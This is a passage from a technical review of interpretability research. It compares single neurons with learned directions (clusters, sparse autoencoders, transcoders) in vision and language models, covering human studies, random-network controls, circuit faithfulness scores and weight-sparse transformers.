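The three-channel layer shows how this could happen. Channel 1 responds equally to cats and cars, so its top five images might be three cats and two cars. Four of the ten possible pairs would then match, meaning both images show the same kind of thing. A clustering method would find one group of cat vectors and one of car vectors. Along the average cat vector, a cat of strength 1 gives a reading of 1 and a car of the same strength gives 0.5, so the top five images would all be cats and all ten pairs would match.

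The calculation never uses the next layer's weights, so the cluster direction would get the same perfect score even if no later filter distinguished cats from cars. Clustering finds places where many activation vectors lie close together, and the images at such a place usually look alike. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar argument about the patterns in BERT's random directions.

Klindt and colleagues also found that the index dropped sharply for points between two cluster averages. Not every direction does equally well, then, but we would expect this drop from clustering alone, since there are fewer similar images between clusters. They found the same advantage for clusters over single neurons in recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, and suggest that the brain may use superposition, though clustering alone could also explain that result.

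In the experiments with people, non-negative matrix factorization finds directions that account for much of the activity in a set of images, and participants judge whether images with high activation along such a direction look alike. Human judgments of likeness are better than LPIPS scores, but they provide no more information about whether the network uses the direction.

To estimate how much each direction mattered to the network's decisions, Colin and colleagues multiplied the direction's strength in an image by the rate at which the class score changed with that strength. In ResNet50, learned directions and channels did not differ significantly in importance, and in VGG16 the learned directions mattered slightly more.

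This makes it likely that the learned directions were relevant to the output. But a direction can affect the class score just because it overlaps with channels that do, and the test included no random directions for comparison. A stronger test would remove each direction and measure how much the network's performance drops, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues did with channels and random directions.

Another concern is that top images are weak evidence of how a direction behaves over the rest of its range. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) checked this by scoring explanations only on randomly selected pieces of text, without adding those with the highest activations. The scores fell considerably, but the SAE's directions still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers. So their advantage doesn't depend entirely on top examples,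 at least for text.

### The same tests on untrained networks

An untrained network shows how much of a result comes from the images and the method rather than from learning. Klindt and colleagues repeated their comparison on a network with random initial weights and found that the cluster directions already beat the channels. Even random filters respond similarly to photographs with similar colours, and clustering can group those photographs.

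Training changed what the images had in common. In the untrained network, colour was a good predictor of which images activated a channel or direction, and class labels predicted this better after training than before. A gap between channels and learned directions is therefore weak evidence of learned features, and a shift from colours to kinds of object is better evidence. However, the largest improvement in the trained network was for colour, which an untrained network also captures.

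Colin and colleagues tested only trained networks. If people also did better with learned directions in an untrained ResNet50, some of the 8.9-point gap in Experiment II would have to come from the factorization and the photographs.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on SAEs for the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they used the weights from before training.

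Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, wrote an explanation of each SAE direction from text that activated it. It was then given passages with some words marked and had to pick out the marks that fitted the explanation. A direction counted as interpretable if Llama could do this. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, so the problem isn't equally severe at every size.

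In a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. The scores fell to near chance. This suggests that random networks did well because they still received the same vector each time a word appeared. Even an untrained network can have a direction that responds to one word, and such a direction is easy to explain.

The trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens activated a direction. In the trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as they would if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random models, most directions responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. As with the image classifier, comparing trained and random models doesn't settle whether training made the directions more coherent, but it does show that training changed what they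 respond to.

Heap and colleagues did not compare SAE directions with neurons, so their result concerns the score rather than the choice of directions. The result may also depend on the data. They cite an earlier study of chess-playing models, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Individual words are rare and meaningful before a network processes them, but a useful chess idea, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't marked in the input.

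### What people can guess by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (May 2026) criticized the two-choice test itself in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They ran it on two networks but replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the activation range, which reveal little about what a channel detects. Participants should have been right half the time, but they were right in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could still rule out whichever candidate resembled the weakly activating images.

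Measuring from the new baselines reverses the ranking of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reported in 2023 that people were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline, while ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own.

The criticism also affects the comparison of channels with learned directions, because nobody has measured the baseline for learned directions. If elimination is easier with their images, part of their advantage does not come from people understanding them. But the matched categories in Experiment II were meant to make elimination harder, and the advantage grew, so elimination probably does not explain all of it.

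Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice test with two tasks that participants could not answer by elimination. Participants first studied a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate a direction, and maps showing where it is active in each photograph. In the first task, they clicked where they expected the direction to be active in a new photograph. In the second, they described the direction in their own words.

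The score for a click depends on how the activity at that spot ranks within the photograph, adjusted so that a spot with average activity scores 0.5. If 70% of the photograph is less active than the average and the click lands on a spot more active than 85% of the photograph, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.75. The adjustment makes scores for directions that are active in a small area comparable with scores for those active across most of the photograph.

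One study tested SAE directions from the last layer of six vision transformers, using the responses of 377 people. The median click score was 86% for a standard classifier trained with labels, and between 71% and 80% for four newer general-purpose models of similar size. People were most confident when describing the directions of DINOv2, which had the lowest click score, and this suggests that confidence is a poor measure of understanding. The study did not include channels, so we can't tell from it whether they would have scored lower.

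Colin and colleagues' study includes a useful test of whether an interpretable direction must be one that the network itself singles out. They trained a second SAE on each model from different random weights, and counted a direction as stable if the second SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.5. In CLIP, one of the four newer models, only half the directions were stable. Leaving out the unstable ones lowered the median click score from 79.7% to 76.4%. The unstable directions were therefore no harder for people to interpret, so being interpretable doesn't show that a direction reflects more than the particular SAE training run that produced it.

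### Measures that disagree

If human tests are slow and imperfect, a reliable automatic measure would be valuable. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026) compared seven measures of vision SAEs, including how accurately an SAE reconstructs the activations, how many directions it uses at once, and how similar its directions are to one another.

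They also adapted an *autointerpretability score* from work on language models. A captioning model describes each of 16 patches in an image. A language model reads the captions from five images that strongly activate a direction, along with each patch's activation, and writes a one-sentence explanation. It then uses this explanation to predict the activation of patches in ten other images from their captions. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the score dropped from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions carry relevant information.

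They calculated the seven measures for 27 combinations of SAE design, vision model and dataset. Of the 21 pairs of measures, only three had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and only one of these had the expected sign. In one of the other two, SAEs that used fewer directions at once tended to contain pairs of nearly identical directions, although the theory behind SAEs implies that their directions should overlap little. The autointerpretability score did not correlate strongly with any other measure.

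We can't tell which measure is wrong just from their disagreement, so Chiaburu and colleagues compared the autointerpretability score with human performance. Sixteen people did the same explaining and predicting as the language model, by eye. Their scores for individual images correlated at 0.62 with the model's (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is encouraging but weak support for the autointerpretability score, since it comes from 14 images and two directions, for branches and water, both easy to name.

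Two of the three SAE designs were also unusually dense, with about 6,100 and 2,460 of their 12,288 directions active for each patch, compared with 32 in the SAEs that Heap and colleagues trained. These two designs hardly describe an image as a sum of a few parts. The measures might agree better for sparser SAEs.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared SAE directions with the raw coordinates of DINOv2's activations and got opposite results from the two measures designed to capture interpretability. In the final layer, the SAE directions had the higher autointerpretability score (0.35 against 0.28), but the raw coordinates had the higher *monosemanticity score* (0.060 against 0.050). The results split the same way in three earlier layers, but there they had to exclude between 127 and 181 of the 200 raw coordinates because the actual and predicted activations were all zero.

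The definition of the monosemanticity score may explain much of the conflict. The score scales each direction's activations to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies the similarity of every pair of images by both activations, and averages over all pairs in the dataset. Suppose a direction has an activation of 1 for ten identical images out of 1,000 and 0 for the rest. Only 90 of the 999,000 ordered pairs contribute, so the direction scores 0.00009. If the average similarity between images is 0.2, a coordinate with an activation of about 0.5 for every image scores about 0.05. The measure therefore favours coordinates that are active for most images over directions that respond to one rare thing.

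## Language-model circuits traced through single neurons

Human ratings and automatic scores measure whether the inputs that activate a direction have something in common. Another way to compare neurons with learned directions is to count how many of each are needed to explain one network behavior. By this measure, single neurons in language models have recently matched the directions that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find. This is the strongest recent evidence for the neuron basis, but it depends on reading the neurons at the right point in the network.

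### Where a transformer's neurons sit

A transformer language model splits text into tokens and keeps a vector for each one, called the *residual stream*. Every layer updates this vector in two steps. Attention adds information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and then a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) works on each token's vector separately. If r is the residual stream, a simple MLP computes

h = ReLU(W_in r)

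m = W_out h

and adds m to r. The entries of h are the MLP's neurons, and their values are its *activations*. The vector m is its *output*. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers. In each of them h has 14,336 entries, while m and r have 4,096.

The ReLU acts on each entry of h separately, so h has a privileged basis for the same reason that a convolutional layer's channels do. No such function acts on m, so, as with word embeddings, we could rotate the whole residual stream, including m, and adjust the matrices that write to it and read from it, without changing the model's predictions. The architecture therefore does little to align features with the axes of m or r, though details of training might.

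Llama replaces the ReLU with a *gate*, which passes one reading of r through a smooth function similar to the ReLU and multiplies the result by a second reading of r. The multiplication still happens neuron by neuron, so the axes of h remain special, but a neuron's activation can now be negative as well as positive.

The choice between h and m affects how many parts we need to keep. Suppose a neuron has the value 2 and W_out writes it along (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The output is then (1, 1, 1, 1), and a later layer that reads along the same direction gets 2. Keeping only this neuron preserves that reading, but keeping only one entry of the output reduces it to 0.5, and we need all four entries to restore it. In Llama, one neuron can write to thousands of entries.

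### The evidence against single neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 directions on 8 billion of the layer's activation vectors, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 directions.

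One of the researchers rated a sample of neurons and SAE directions without knowing which were which. The rater saw examples from 11 bands covering the whole range of activation, because top examples alone can mislead. A high score required a confident explanation that fitted both the inputs and the tokens that the neuron or direction made more likely. Bricken and colleagues considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for the SAE directions and 0 for the neurons, which means the rater could form no hypothesis about the typical neuron.

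An automatic test showed a smaller gap. The language model Claude wrote an explanation of each neuron or SAE direction, then used it to judge whether the neuron or direction promoted a given token. Claude was right 74% of the time for SAE directions and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

One SAE direction responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this direction is active. Among the top 20 examples for each of the 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues found only one in Arabic. The direction has weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons, so inspecting neurons one at a time would not have revealed it. Removing the direction made the model's predictions of Arabic text worse, which shows that the model uses it. A second transformer, trained from different random weights, had a direction whose activations had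 a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

Results like these suggested that any account of a model's behaviour in terms of neurons would be impractically long. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) argued that a typical feature combines so many neurons that tracing it through them is intractable. They gave this as a reason to replace each MLP with a *transcoder*, a wider, more sparsely active network that imitates the MLP.

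### Scoring a circuit

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. A *circuit* is a small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour, and the main behaviour they studied was subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find the circuit and 40 more to test it.

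The model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*. Let m be the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. To test a set C of neurons, Arora and colleagues froze every neuron outside C at its average activation over the dataset and measured m again. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the intact model and ∅ is the model with all neurons frozen. A second score, which they call completeness, uses the same formula but freezes the neurons in C and leaves the others alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If m is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything frozen, 3.6 with only the circuit working and 0.2 with only the rest working, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05. The word "completeness" refers here to a single behaviour. A set of neurons can have a perfect score and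 still leave out most of what a layer represents.

No one can test every possible set of neurons, so Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect on m and kept the neurons with the largest effects. They made two changes to earlier comparisons, both involving this search.

### Activations, and a better ranking

Earlier circuit studies had compared SAE directions with the entries of the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, and the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100, which removed most of the SAEs' advantage. Bricken and colleagues had already used activations as their neurons, so this criticism does not apply to them.

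The second change was to the ranking. A simple estimate of a neuron's effect multiplies the difference in its value between the singular and the plural sentence by the gradient of m, the rate at which m changes with the neuron's value. That rate may vary between the two values, so the usual method, *integrated gradients*, moves the neuron from one value to the other in steps and averages the gradients. This method is slow and can be noisy in deep models.

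Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP. For each sentence, RelP treats every nonlinear operation as multiplication by a constant, fixed at the value it has on that sentence, so a single gradient is enough. RelP halves the gradient at gates, which multiply two values, to avoid counting their product twice. For example, the product of 3 and 2 is 6, but multiplying each factor by its own gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. These approximations affect only the ranking, because the researchers measured faithfulness and completeness on the original model.

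With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE directions. With RelP, this difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures in Llama 3.1 8B. The model has 458,752 neurons, so this is about one in 2,300. The count includes a neuron twice if it appears at two token positions, much as a convolutional channel contains one neuron for each position, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

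In two Gemma 2 models, activations also gave circuits about 100 times smaller than outputs did, nearly as small as those of the SAE directions. But the SAEs in these comparisons decomposed the residual stream or the outputs of the MLPs and attention, not the activations h, so we don't know whether an SAE trained on h, like those of Bricken and colleagues, would have given smaller circuits than the neurons. A better ranking method shrank the neuron circuits, so another might also shrink the SAE circuits.

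Freezing neurons at their averages also makes the task easier than it sounds, because the averages still carry whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, and attention still works normally. The 200 neurons account for the choice between singular and plural, a small part of what the MLPs do with such a sentence.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a multi-step task. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had used cross-layer transcoders, whose learned features can write to several later layers, to find such intermediate steps in another model.

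In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the tracing selected 257 neurons for this question. Arora and colleagues left out 12 neurons that appeared in every task and at many positions. From the 257, they picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had described.

| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
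| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

To test each group, they multiplied its activations by a constant and checked the model's answer. For every group except "state", this changed the top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group had a similar effect on most of the 50 questions in the dataset. It could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

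This is good evidence that some single neurons have a consistent, understandable effect. It is weaker evidence about the typical neuron in the circuit, since the researchers chose the 23 because their descriptions made sense, and 234 others remain unexplained. They also chose each group's constant from between −4 and 4, which gave them some freedom to get the expected result.

### Small circuits of mixed neurons

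A circuit can be small even if its neurons have several meanings, because most of those meanings never come up in the task. Suppose we show the three-channel layer described earlier only single cats and single cars, in equal numbers. Let m be the cat reading minus the car reading when the input is a cat. We freeze channels at their average activations, (0.71, 0.35, 0.35).

| Channels left working | m for a cat | Faithfulness |
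|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Channels 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Channels 2 and 3 form a perfect circuit, with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Both also respond to trees, but the test does not detect this.

Similarly, in one of Llama's agreement circuits, the highest-ranked neuron at the last noun is positive for the English pronoun "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another neuron is positive at the end of pairs of names, such as "Chen and Sandino", and negative for plural words in languages other than English. Both can help choose between "has" and "have" in English sentences, though neither is a detector of singular or plural. Other neurons in the circuit are easier to label, including one that responds to plural nouns in several languages.

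A neuron's description can also miss what the neuron does in a circuit. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that mattered only for sums ending in a particular digit. They found at least one good match for each digit. One of the neurons that matched 7 ranked a sum ending in 7 above a sum ending in another digit 99% of the time. Its automatic description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about American presidents. A reader would learn nothing about addition from this description, though the years' shared last digit is a clue in hindsight.

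Conversely, a small circuit does not reveal what else the layer represents. Neurons that represent Arabic script would not affect whether Llama writes "has" or "have", so they would not appear in that circuit. Tracing more behaviours would add neurons and give the same neurons more roles, but the result would still cover only the behaviours that someone had thought to trace.

Even a sparse circuit may be too large to interpret. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and removed connections instead of neurons, but they needed to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group them. If the useful unit is a group, such as the two "Texas" neurons, it is still a combination of neurons, though a much smaller one than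 the Arabic direction.

### What learned directions cost

Arora and colleagues argue that SAEs and transcoders have drawbacks of their own, so researchers should first find out how much they can learn from neurons. This practical argument doesn't require every neuron to have a single meaning.

One drawback of using directions is reconstruction error. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with a reconstruction from 4,096 directions, they kept only 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions, measured by the loss. With 131,072 directions they kept 94.5%. The part that the directions fail to reconstruct still affects the model, so circuit studies have to account for it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026), for example, adds it back as a separate error term and holds it fixed, so that the model's outputs stay the same. This term has no interpretation and can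 contain anything the directions miss. Circuits traced through neurons need no error term, because neuron activations are the quantities the model computes.

Learned directions also depend on choices unrelated to the model, such as how many directions to learn. Bricken and colleagues found one direction for base64, a way of writing data as text, when they learned 512 directions, three when they learned 4,096, and many more when they learned 16,384. Using SAEs to follow a model through its own training also takes a lot of computation, because each new SAE must be trained.

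A more serious worry is that a learned replacement may reproduce the right behaviour by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose computation is known. The transcoders could turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of single-step ones with the same result. Such an error would matter for the Dallas question, which is meant to test whether the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. The toy model shows only that these errors can occur, and the neuron circuit, which contains no transcoder, gives some independent support for the Texas step.

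### Training with mostly zero weights

Bricken and colleagues tried to get neurons with single meanings by changing the training so that few were active at a time, but the neurons still had mixed meanings even when only one was active at once. Training favours mixing because it can give better predictions. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly but must give the other three equal probability in all other cases, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the model always splits its prediction equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

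Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the connections instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They could therefore spread a model's computation over more neurons without adding connections.

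Sparse weights also make the axes of the residual stream matter. A neuron that reads along (1, 0) needs one connection. If the residual stream is rotated by 45°, the neuron has to read along (0.71, 0.71), which takes two. An ordinary transformer can accommodate this rotation, but a sparse one would need many connections that the sparsity constraint forbids, so sparse training favors keeping each concept on few axes.

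Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well, again holding everything outside the circuit at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary, *dense* models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

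Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

Some neurons in these models still have several meanings. Gao and colleagues checked parts of the string circuit across their whole training dataset and found that some but not all had a single meaning. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several parts that also did other things, though much less so than in dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

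Whether the circuits show how the models actually work is less certain. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates Gao and colleagues' main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the models' true computations. Gao and colleagues had warned that freezing parts of a model at their average values is an imperfect test. Arora and colleagues used the same kind of test, so the warning applies to their circuits too.

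Sparse models have cleaner neurons but need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger improved this trade-off.

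They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together with *bridges*, which translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. They changed one channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The translation from the sparse model to the dense one is linear, so one channel of the sparse model corresponds to a direction in the dense model's activation space, and that direction need not lie along an axis.
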